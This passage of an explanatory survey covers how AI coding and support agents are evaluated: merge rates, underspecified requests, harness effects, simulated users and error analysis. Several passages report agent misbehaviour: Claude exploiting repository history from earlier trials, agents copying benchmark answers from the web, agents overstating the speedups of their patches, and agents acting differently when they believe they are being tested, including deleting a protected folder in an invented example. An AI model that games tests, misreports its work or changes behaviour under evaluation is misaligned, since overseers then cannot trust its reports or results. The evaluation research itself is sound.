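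The best model on the October version of Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The same model scored 67.3% on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which also has must-pass criteria based on what a maintainer would refuse. Neither score is an estimate of how many patches real projects would merge, because both benchmarks use deliberately difficult tasks and give partial credit. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such products. But the scores suggest that maintainers' standards remain hard to meet for models much newer than those in METR's study.

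For example, in one FrontierCode task, the agent must write a helper function that prints warnings to the error stream, and use it everywhere the program prints a warning. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest to the error stream directly. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to where the helper sends warnings would affect only the first line.

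This blocker resembles the narrow tests that OpenAI criticised, since it enforces a way of writing the code that the request doesn't specify. But a maintainer decided that this blocker was worth refusing a patch over, and nobody decided that about the function name `get_annotation` in pylint-4551. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns what reviewers asked for during real code reviews into separate tests. Many patches that passed the functional tests failed these.

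### What projects merge in practice

Agents now submit enough pull requests to public projects for researchers to study real merge decisions. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five agents. The rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. These rates are mostly higher than the acceptance rates in METR's study, but they depend on much more than code quality.

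For one thing, agents do different kinds of work. In a sample from the same five agents, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found merge rates of 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. An agent that mostly edits documentation can have a high merge rate even if it is poor at fixing bugs.

Some projects also merged agents' work without anyone reviewing it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of about 14%. Older merge rates are therefore particularly poor evidence of what a careful maintainer would accept.

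The mix of projects can even reverse a comparison between agents and humans. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined code that sets up servers and cloud services. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement and 78.9% of those by humans. But within the same project, the merge rate was 4.0 points lower for undisclosed agent pull requests than for human ones, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed ones. Agents had a higher overall rate because more of their work went to projects that merge readily.

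A merge doesn't prove that the code does what its author says, either. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged patches in which agents claimed to have made software faster. Eighteen achieved the claimed speedup, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Whether a project merged such a patch depended more on its history with the agent than on what the patch contained. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% as agents built up a track record in a project.

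### Does merged code last?

Maintainers who merge bad code might soon have to rewrite it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. In the main analysis of their earlier study of these lines, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of agents' lines by the end of 2025, compared with 34.5% of humans' lines.

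Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions, so Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison of agent and human code in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to go longer without changes than human code. For Devin, which works more autonomously, the result depended on whether the researchers treated each line as independent. When they did, they found that Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When they accounted for the fact that one commit often changes many lines in a project, they found this in only three. They found no difference within projects.

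These results are some reassurance that maintainers aren't merging a lot of code they soon have to replace. But they cover only code that passed review, and a line can also survive because nobody uses it or wants to change it.

### Does the agent save the developer time?

Whether a patch is accepted also doesn't show how much work that took. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). This surprised METR because the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench issues on their own. METR later wrote that the slowdown is slightly less surprising given the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers.

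The follow-up began in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten developers from the first experiment now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no change. The true savings are probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR considers the new estimates unreliable but thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

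Asking developers is easier, but in the first experiment they overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected the increase in value to be smaller than the increase in speed, because people also use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

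## How do users' requests differ from benchmark tasks?

SWE-bench's hidden tests and METR's maintainers both evaluated patches for problems reported in GitHub issues. Developers ask coding agents for many things besides patches. When they want a patch, their requests usually contain less information than a GitHub issue.

### What SWE-bench Verified covers

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined the benchmark's 500 tasks for Epoch AI. Nearly half come from Django, one of the benchmark's 12 Python projects. About 87% are bug fixes, 9% feature requests, and 4% refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does.

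Most of the tasks are small. The developers who screened them for OpenAI estimated that an engineer who knew the project would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. In the quickest group, the gold patches change five lines on average. The time estimates may be too low, since METR timed engineers on four tasks from that group and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

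SWE-bench favours small tasks because it draws them from merged pull requests that also change test files, and these are often isolated fixes. OpenAI then removed issues with vague descriptions to create SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain point out that engineers also design features and restructure code, often from vague instructions.

### What developers ask agents to do

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset of almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 prompts. The developers work on over 700 public projects and had installed a tool from the company Entire that saves each session alongside the code.

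A language model labelled each prompt by its main purpose. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code (18.2%), followed by version control, such as committing or merging changes (12.6%). Debugging and writing new code each made up 12.1%. Another 31.5% fell under "other", partly because the model labelled each prompt without the surrounding conversation. In a quarter of sessions, the developer wrote all the code that went into the project and used the agent only for help such as explanations and debugging. SWE-bench grades agents by testing their patches, so it can't grade explanations.

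These percentages are approximate. The labelling model agreed with human labels on 76 of 100 prompts. The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. A company with a private codebase might see a different mix. The dataset also misses some failures, because a session may leave no record if the developer throws away everything the agent wrote.

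### How much a request tells the agent

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compares real requests with benchmark tasks, using an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions. Because SWE-bench gives an agent a single message, the researchers looked only at the first request in each session. They kept the 1,589 that asked for debugging or new code, about 27% of the total. More than half of these were not the user's own writing. For example, 523 were plans that Claude Code had drafted. Removing such cases left 718 requests, 427 for bug fixes and 291 for features.

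The researchers then had a language model classify the information in these requests and in 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, using categories based on GitHub's issue templates. The table shows how many requests and tasks contained each kind of information.

| Information | What it includes | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem statement | The failure, with any error message, or the feature the user wants | Nearly all | All |
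| Desired behavior (bug fixes) | What should have happened instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps (bug fixes) | Steps or code that trigger the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment (bug fixes) | Operating system and software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (features) | The problem or limitation behind the request | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Additional information | Anything else, such as links or dates | 27–30% | 48–53% |

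In 88% of real requests, the user gave a problem statement and at most some additional information, which was true of only 7% of benchmark tasks. Users wrote 87% of real requests casually, while 94% of benchmark tasks were written formally. Real requests still average 1,427 characters, presumably because some users paste in long error logs, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks.

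Some of the detail in the benchmark tasks comes from requirements that Pro's writers added. An agent in a real project may also have information beyond the first request, such as a file of standing instructions.

### The same tasks in users' words

To measure how much the missing information matters, Kim and colleagues rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests. They wanted to remove one kind of information at a time, so they needed tasks that contained every kind, and only 302 did. Another 101 bug fixes lacked only the environment details, which the researchers filled in from the software the benchmark supplies for running the task. After quality checks, 381 tasks remained (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests). These were harder than the tasks left out. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them in their original form and 63.0% of the rest.

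A language model rewrote each task in the casual style of SWE-chat but kept code, error messages and file paths unchanged. The researchers then removed information until the mix of details in the tasks matched real requests. About 73% of the tasks kept only the problem statement, and the rest also kept the additional information. One Django task became "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." The repository, the gold patch and the hidden tests stayed the same.

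Seven models attempted both versions of every task three times, in the same simple harness. All of them solved fewer of the rewritten tasks, by 6.4 percentage points on average:

| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
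| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

MiMo V2.5 Pro rises from fourth place to second on the rewritten tasks, but this is weak evidence that it does relatively better on realistic requests. It trailed Qwen3.7 Plus by 1.0 point on the original tasks and led by 0.5 on the rewritten ones, and scores varied by about that much between runs. Kim and colleagues report a larger shift of 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3) when a task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least two of three runs. But they selected this comparison from 21 pairs of models, and one of that many could show such a shift by chance.

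A team choosing between these two models would do better to compare their prices. MiMo V2.5 Pro cost 6.5 cents per rewritten task and Qwen3.7 Plus cost 16.1 cents, and the difference was similar on the original tasks.

The study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at working out what a user wants from a short request.

### Which missing information matters?

Kim and colleagues also ran four of the models on the tasks while removing one kind of information at a time. For bug fixes, removing the additional information, the environment details and the reproduction steps lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points in total. Then removing the desired behavior lowered it by another 8.0 points, with similar losses for all four models.

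For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered the four models' scores by an average of 3.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, which accounted for about half of the total drop, and the other three models' losses were too small to distinguish from chance. Rewording tasks in casual language without removing anything had no consistent effect.

One of the rewritten bug reports shows why the desired behavior matters. A Sphinx user gets a duplicate-term warning for two glossary terms that differ only in capitalization, and asks the agent to fix the error. The agent can't tell from the request whether Sphinx should treat the two spellings as separate terms or as one term without a warning. But an agent that can run the software can often reproduce a bug and look up version numbers itself, which may be why removing those details did little harm. Leaving out the reason for a new feature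 also does less harm, because the request already specifies what the feature should do.

Another experiment suggests that error messages matter most. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed up to three kinds of information from Verified issues, and an open-weight model's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error had the strongest association with success, about three times as strong as information about the expected behavior, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank them firmly. This is compatible with the results from RealSWE, which counts error messages as part of the problem statement and never removes them. Users reporting a bug would therefore probably get better results if they pasted in the error message and added a sentence about what should have happened.

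### Microsoft's earlier rewrite

Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already tried a similar approach at Microsoft, in *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025). They studied usage data from a popular chat-based coding agent to learn how developers phrase requests, then rewrote formal GitHub issues in that style. They applied this to SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript tasks in a multi-language benchmark, and a private benchmark of C# tasks. They concluded that testing with the original issues overestimates some models' abilities by more than 50% on the public benchmarks and by about 10–16% on the private one.

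These figures appear to be relative, so they can't be compared directly with RealSWE's 6.4 points. For example, if a model solves 45% of the original tasks and 30% of the rewritten ones, the difference is 15 points, and its original score is 50% too high. Measured the same way, the original scores in RealSWE are 12% to 19% too high, which is close to Microsoft's result for its private benchmark.

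Memorisation could help explain why the public benchmarks show a larger effect. The original wording of a public issue might cue a model to reproduce a fix from its training data, and rewriting the issue would remove that cue. RealSWE gives this idea little support, since its models did about as well when the researchers changed only the style. However, the code and error messages stayed the same, and they might be enough of a cue. The Microsoft study can't settle the question because, as Kim and colleagues point out, its rewrites changed several properties of each request at once.

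### Is part of the drop unfair grading?

RealSWE's hidden tests may check details that the shortened request leaves out. An agent could then fail even though the user would accept its work, as happened with the SWE-Bench Pro task whose tests expected "Sample" instead of "Sample.app".

The risk is greatest for tasks from Pro, which make up at least 45% of the 381. Kim and colleagues merged Pro's lists of requirements into the issue text before sorting it, so removing the desired behavior from a bug report could also remove requirements that the tests depend on. But they kept the separate list of function and class names that Pro supplies for some tasks, which should prevent failures caused by names the agent couldn't have known.

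Success fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes but only 3.7 on feature requests, which fits this explanation. A requirement about the correct result would usually count as desired behavior in a bug report, which the short version leaves out, but as part of the problem statement in a feature request, which it keeps. However, genuine misunderstandings would produce the same pattern, because an agent that doesn't know the desired behavior may well build something the user doesn't want.

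People who know the projects could separate the two explanations by reading the failed patches alongside the short requests and judging which patches a user would accept. RealSWE's validation checked the rewritten requests but not the grading of the patches. The 6.4-point drop therefore measures how much worse agents did at meeting the original specification. The share of patches that users would accept could have fallen by less.

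Some newer benchmarks avoid fixed tests for this reason. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses 109 tasks built from real coding sessions. A language model grades the results against a rubric of behaviors, so agents can meet a request in different ways. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2026) uses tasks whose graders check how the finished game, app or website behaves.

Rubrics can also be unfair. In the SWE-Together tasks that had a reference patch from the original session, only about 78% of those patches passed. About a third of the goals they missed were ones no patch can meet, because they concerned the process, such as explaining the change to the user.

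### What changes when the user can reply?

RealSWE's agents got one message and no follow-up, whereas real users often step in. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was still broken. That 46% also includes cases where users changed their requirements. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

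Agents can recover much of the missing information by asking questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) gave agents shortened Verified issues and required them to question a simulated user, played by a language model that had the full issue. This raised success rates by up to 74% relative to the short issue alone. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues. The simulated user could also name the files to change, which many real users couldn't do, but Claude Sonnet 4 obtained this information on only 12% of tasks. The models rarely asked questions unless instructed to, so a product team may have to build this step into its agent.

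Agents can also do worse when users reveal their requirements over a longer conversation. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) converted 75 benchmark tasks into sessions in which a simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements one at a time. They graded the final work the same way as in the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it got all the requirements at the start and 26.7% when they came gradually. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

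Missing information explains little of this drop. A language model labelled the causes of failure, and only about 12% of its labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which the agent can't fairly be blamed for missing. Around a third were for requirements that the agent had received earlier but never carried out, and another third were for technical mistakes. So an agent that does well with a complete specification can still struggle to keep track of one that arrives in pieces.

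Corrections also take the user's time. In SWE-Together, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of tasks and needed about 1.4 corrections per task, while MiniMax 2.7 solved 40% and needed about 2.2. Across the seven models Wu and colleagues tested, those that solved more tasks generally needed fewer corrections, so counting corrections would hardly change the ranking. The count would still help a team decide whether an agent is worth using, since a developer who has to correct it twice on a five-line fix might have been quicker without it.

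## How much do the harness, the test environment and simulated users change a score?

The RealSWE experiment changed what users asked for and kept the rest of the test the same. Evaluators can also keep the tasks fixed and change the harness, the files the agent can open, or the simulated user it talks to. Any of these can change a score about as much as switching models.

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers by running the papers' code. According to Anthropic's engineers, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it, then 95% after Anthropic fixed bugs in the benchmark and moved the model to a less constrained harness. A researcher at the company had found that one grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Some instructions were also ambiguous, and some of the papers' code gave slightly different results on every run, so nobody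 could reproduce the expected number exactly. The engineers don't give a score for each change separately, so the harness could account for a few of the 53 points or for most of them.

### The same model in different harnesses

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared harnesses more systematically. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a harness built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on the hard version of CORE-Bench, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

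Opus 4.5 may have shown the opposite effect on CORE-Bench, since its higher score came with fewer constraints. Perhaps detailed guidance helps weaker models but hinders stronger ones. If so, a harness tuned for last year's model could limit how well this year's performs.

The choice of harness can also favour one company's models. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Running the benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of a harness effect, but the two runs also used different models, so the harnesses explain only part of the ninefold difference in cost.

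Raising a model's reasoning effort, which lets it think for longer before it acts, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Some providers also replaced the weights behind a model's name without notice, so the model itself could change between runs.

By October 2026, the leaderboard covered 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 harnesses, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). But only nine models had run on every benchmark, and many combinations of model and harness were missing because agent runs are expensive. Researchers can therefore only partly separate a model's effect from its harness's. A product team's job is simpler because it can test each candidate model in the harness it plans to ship.

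The eval still needs tasks that are long and complex enough to show what the model can do. Anthropic's engineers write that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's one-shot coding evals missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built an eval in which the model works as an agent.

### Faults in the test environment

Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search 1,634 traces from three benchmarks for problems. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had hit at least one obstacle in the harness or environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a software library it couldn't load. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, because an agent can get past a missing file and still give a wrong answer. Some of them also exist outside the test. A website that shows a shopping agent a CAPTCHA, a puzzle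 meant to keep bots out, will probably do so in production too.

Conflicting instructions caused other failures. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, requires agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the harness required them to return an answer anyway and mark a separate field as "false". Some models wrote an explanation in the answer field, which the grader counted as an attempted answer.

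Some faults raise scores instead. A harness in τ-bench's official repository included actual test tasks among the worked examples it gave the agent. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent got the correct answer from a copy of the benchmark or a paper online. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Doing nothing can pass when the airline's policy requires the agent to refuse a request, because refusing and doing nothing both leave the database unchanged.

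### Repeated trials

Even with the model, harness and environment fixed, an agent may pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next. Two measures describe this variation. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, which matters to someone who can pick the best of several drafts. Pass^k is the probability that all of them succeed, which matters to a shop's customers. If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

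pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that gets each cancellation right 75% of the time has a pass^3 of about 42%. If 64 customers each ask for three cancellations, the agent on average gets the first right for 48 of them, the first two right for 36, and all three right for 27. Its pass@3 is 98%, because it gets all three wrong for only one customer in 64 on average. With ten trials, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is below 6%.

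A team can't calculate either figure from an agent's average score alone. Two agents could both average 75%, for example, if the first always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 75% chance of success on every task. Pass^3 is 75% for the first agent and 42% for the second. The shop could make the first agent quite dependable by sending the kinds of request it fails to a person, but it wouldn't know which of the second agent's requests to send. To tell the two agents apart, the team has to run each task several times.

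The formulas also assume that trials don't affect one another. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the repository history left by earlier trials. A shortage of memory on the test machine can instead make several trials fail together. Anthropic's engineers therefore start every trial in a clean environment.

Neither measure shows how bad a failure is. In web benchmarks, an agent scores zero whether it gives no answer or leaks the user's credit card details. Kapoor and colleagues also found agents booking flights with the wrong card, which a customer would mind much more than a refusal.

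### Who chooses the files?

An employee usually has to find the right documents before using them, whereas many benchmarks give the agent a small folder of relevant ones. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much being given such a folder helps the agent. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's donated records, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events that had happened there. In half of the runs, the agent could open the hundreds of files that the employee responsible for the task could see. In the other half, it got only the files one of the experts had picked for that task, typically about nine. The tasks, grading and agent settings stayed the same.

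Over 192 runs, three agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria when given all the company's files and 76.7% when given only the files experts had selected, a difference of 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 15.6). The difference came from finding the evidence. Agents read the documents they needed for 72.8% of the criteria when they had to search all the files, and for 90.4% when they had the experts' selections. Once they had read the right documents, they met the criteria about equally often in both conditions (84.2% and 82.7%).

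Using the experts' selections also narrowed Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6, from 14.2 points with all the files to 7.7. Much of the 14.2-point lead seems to come from Opus being better at finding documents, which matters a lot in a real company.

Hua and Lian found that switching from one expert's files to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the 19.8-point gap between the best and worst agents. The choice of expert had less effect on the overall score, because each expert's files gave the higher pass rate on some tasks. Across all eight tasks, the two experts' selections raised the pass rate by 9.1 and 8.2 points. Some of the 6.6 points is also chance, since the pass rate differed by at least 1.2 points even on the three tasks where the experts picked identical files. The choice of expert therefore matters more in an eval with few tasks, where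 such differences are less likely to average out.

The files that experts selected didn't always make a task easier. On one task, which involved defending a validation, agents scored 13.0 points lower with the selected files than with the full set, although they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence. The study covered only eight tasks from one company, so it can't show how common this is.

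### Simulated users

Testing a support agent requires a customer for it to talk to, and using people is slow and expensive, so τ-bench has a language model play the customer from written instructions. This is much like the simulated users in the coding experiments with follow-up questions and requirements revealed gradually.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of simulated customer changes an agent's score. It used GPT-4o as the support agent on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may be a clearer customer, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

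Seshadri and colleagues then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer with the same agent. Each participant read the instructions for four tasks and tried to get the agent to complete them in a chat. The tasks came from a set of 18, three at each of six difficulty levels. The researchers had set these levels by running each task five times with a simulated customer. The agent had failed all five runs at the hardest level and passed all five at the easiest. The participants were divided into nine groups, most with about 40 people. Six groups were American, split by age and by whether they spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

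The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with simulated customers, averaged over the six difficulty levels. The simulation was therefore off by only about five points overall, but the average error at individual levels, ignoring its direction, was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never passed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had passed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

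Part of the error on the hardest tasks is probably due to how the researchers picked them. An agent can fail five runs by bad luck, so another five runs with the simulated customer might have produced some successes too. This doesn't explain the error on the tasks at 60%. That score is close to the agent's average on the full benchmark, so luck in the selection should not have raised it much. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

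A shop that tested its agent only with simulated customers would also miss that the agent served some groups of customers worse than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of AAVE. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

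Simulated customers also behaved differently from people. They used polite phrases like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They attributed most of the failures with people (62.2%) to the user, who might have misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions.

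That last figure may exaggerate the problem for a real shop, because the participants were following a script about someone else's order and could forget part of it. A real customer knows which jacket she wants to return, but she may also be vague or change her mind in ways a script doesn't cover.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people and 31 simulators on all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. They found that simulators create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. Simulated customers tend to give all their information at the start, and when the agent makes a mistake, they quietly try something else, whereas people object.

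Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behavior, ratings and success rates matched those of people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, higher than GPT-5 at 72.4, though it is older and cheaper. Four models trained specifically to act like users or people did worse than both, scoring from 46.9 to 67.2.

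The better simulators did estimate success rates quite well. With GPT-4o as the customer, the error was 9.6 points, measured much as in Seshadri and colleagues' study, while different groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points. A simulator can therefore estimate a success rate well enough and still be a poor guide to how a conversation feels. Simulators are especially unreliable when they also rate the agent. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the rating scale. τ-bench's own database check can't replace people's ratings either, because it had little relation to how good they thought the service was.

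A team can correct some of these problems. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst. But the team needs some conversations with real users to check whether such a change has helped.

### Agents that do worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. This is the opposite of the common worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

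The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain why. Models often remark during a run that they seem to be in an evaluation, and some go on to speculate about what it measures. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that has to clear disk space might find a folder marked "do not delete". If it assumes that the test is about finishing the job despite obstacles, it may delete the folder, even though it would have stopped and asked in a real company. (This example is invented.)

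The correlation could have other causes, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that an agent's beliefs about a test's purpose can affect the result, but it doesn't prove they cause the whole gap. The comparison also depends on how well the production cases match the tests, since a production case with a clearer warning would be easier to handle.

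For a product team, making the task look like ordinary work is better than telling the agent the purpose of the test. Telling the agent may raise the score, but real users don't say which behavior they are checking. The team can also read the traces of failed trials for places where the agent guessed what the grader wanted.

A test can also penalise an agent for following its instructions exactly. Anthropic's engineers describe tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that stopped at the stated score failed and so did worse than models that ignored it.

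A team can't correct for an unrealistic test by taking a few points off the score, because the test may understate an agent's performance as well as overstate it. Caban proposes a heuristic in which the validity of an evaluation is at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated users and its graders. If these are 70%, 80% and 75%, the evaluation is at most 42% valid. This is a useful reminder that several modest faults can add up to a serious one. But a team can't multiply an agent's score of 80% by that 42% and conclude that it would really succeed about 34% of the time, because a fault that makes an evaluation less valid can either lower the score, as a rigid grader does, or raise it, as an overly helpful simulated customer does.

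A team needs evidence from real use to find out whether its own test overstates or understates performance. OpenAI now tracks the gap between evaluation and production directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists simulated deployment among the company's methods. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* explains that in this method, a new model continues real conversations from an earlier model.

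## How do teams find the tasks their evals should contain?

Many teams with agents in production have no set of eval tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) looked at 20 deployed agents and found that 15 of the teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. The other five had built their own task sets. One started from scratch and had experts label the correct answers, and four used existing records, such as test cases, logs and support tickets.

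Live data measures what a team cares about, but users run into each failure before the team does. Public benchmarks don't solve this problem. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which practitioners called standard benchmarks "useless" for their purposes and said that human evaluation doesn't scale. One way to limit the human work is to read a fairly small number of traces closely and turn the worst failures into tasks that the team can rerun whenever it changes the agent.

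### Error analysis

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who wrote the guide on hamel.dev, call this reading error analysis and consider it the most important part of building evals. They adapted it from qualitative research, where people code interviews in much the same way. It goes like this:

1. Collect about 100 traces that cover different users and kinds of request.
2. Read at least 30 of them without a model's help, and write a free-form note on anything that went wrong from the user's point of view. If several things went wrong, note the first.
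3. Have a model search the remaining traces for similar failures, and accept or reject each one it suggests.
4. Group similar notes and count the traces in each group.
5. Stop when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing groups. If they still do after 100 traces, keep reading.

The reader notes only the first failure because early mistakes often cause later ones. If the agent looks up the wrong customer, everything it says about her orders will be wrong too, and noting each error would count the same problem several times. The reader also waits to look for causes, which makes the reading faster.

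Reading the first 30 traces without a model's help matters because the model's early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss problems that only someone familiar with the product would notice. A model can later propose groups for the reader's notes, but a person needs to check them. Husain and Shankar give the example of a model that puts "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although the first is a stability problem and the second is about speed.

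In their own projects, Husain and Shankar spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. They suggest that a team with nothing in place start by spending half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change.

### From notes to three evals

Suppose the online shop reads 100 traces from its order-cancellation agent. (All the figures in this example are invented.) In 64 of them nothing is wrong. The notes on the other 36 include these:

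- "Two open orders. She said the rug. It cancelled the lamp."
- "Cancellation timed out, agent told him it was all done. Order still live."
- "Only wanted to drop one mug. Whole order gone."
- "Gave her email in the first message, got asked for it twice more."
- "Said yes, then said actually keep it. Cancelled anyway."

The team sorts the notes into groups and decides what to do about each:

| What went wrong | Traces | Decision |
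| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled the whole order when the customer wanted to remove one item | 11 | Build a tool that removes single items |
| Said the order was cancelled when the cancellation had failed | 8 | Write an eval |
| Asked for details the customer had already given | 7 | Change the agent's instructions, then read more traces |
| Cancelled the wrong order | 5 | Write an eval |
| Cancelled after the customer had changed her mind | 2 | Write an eval |
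| Problems that appeared once | 3 | Keep the notes |

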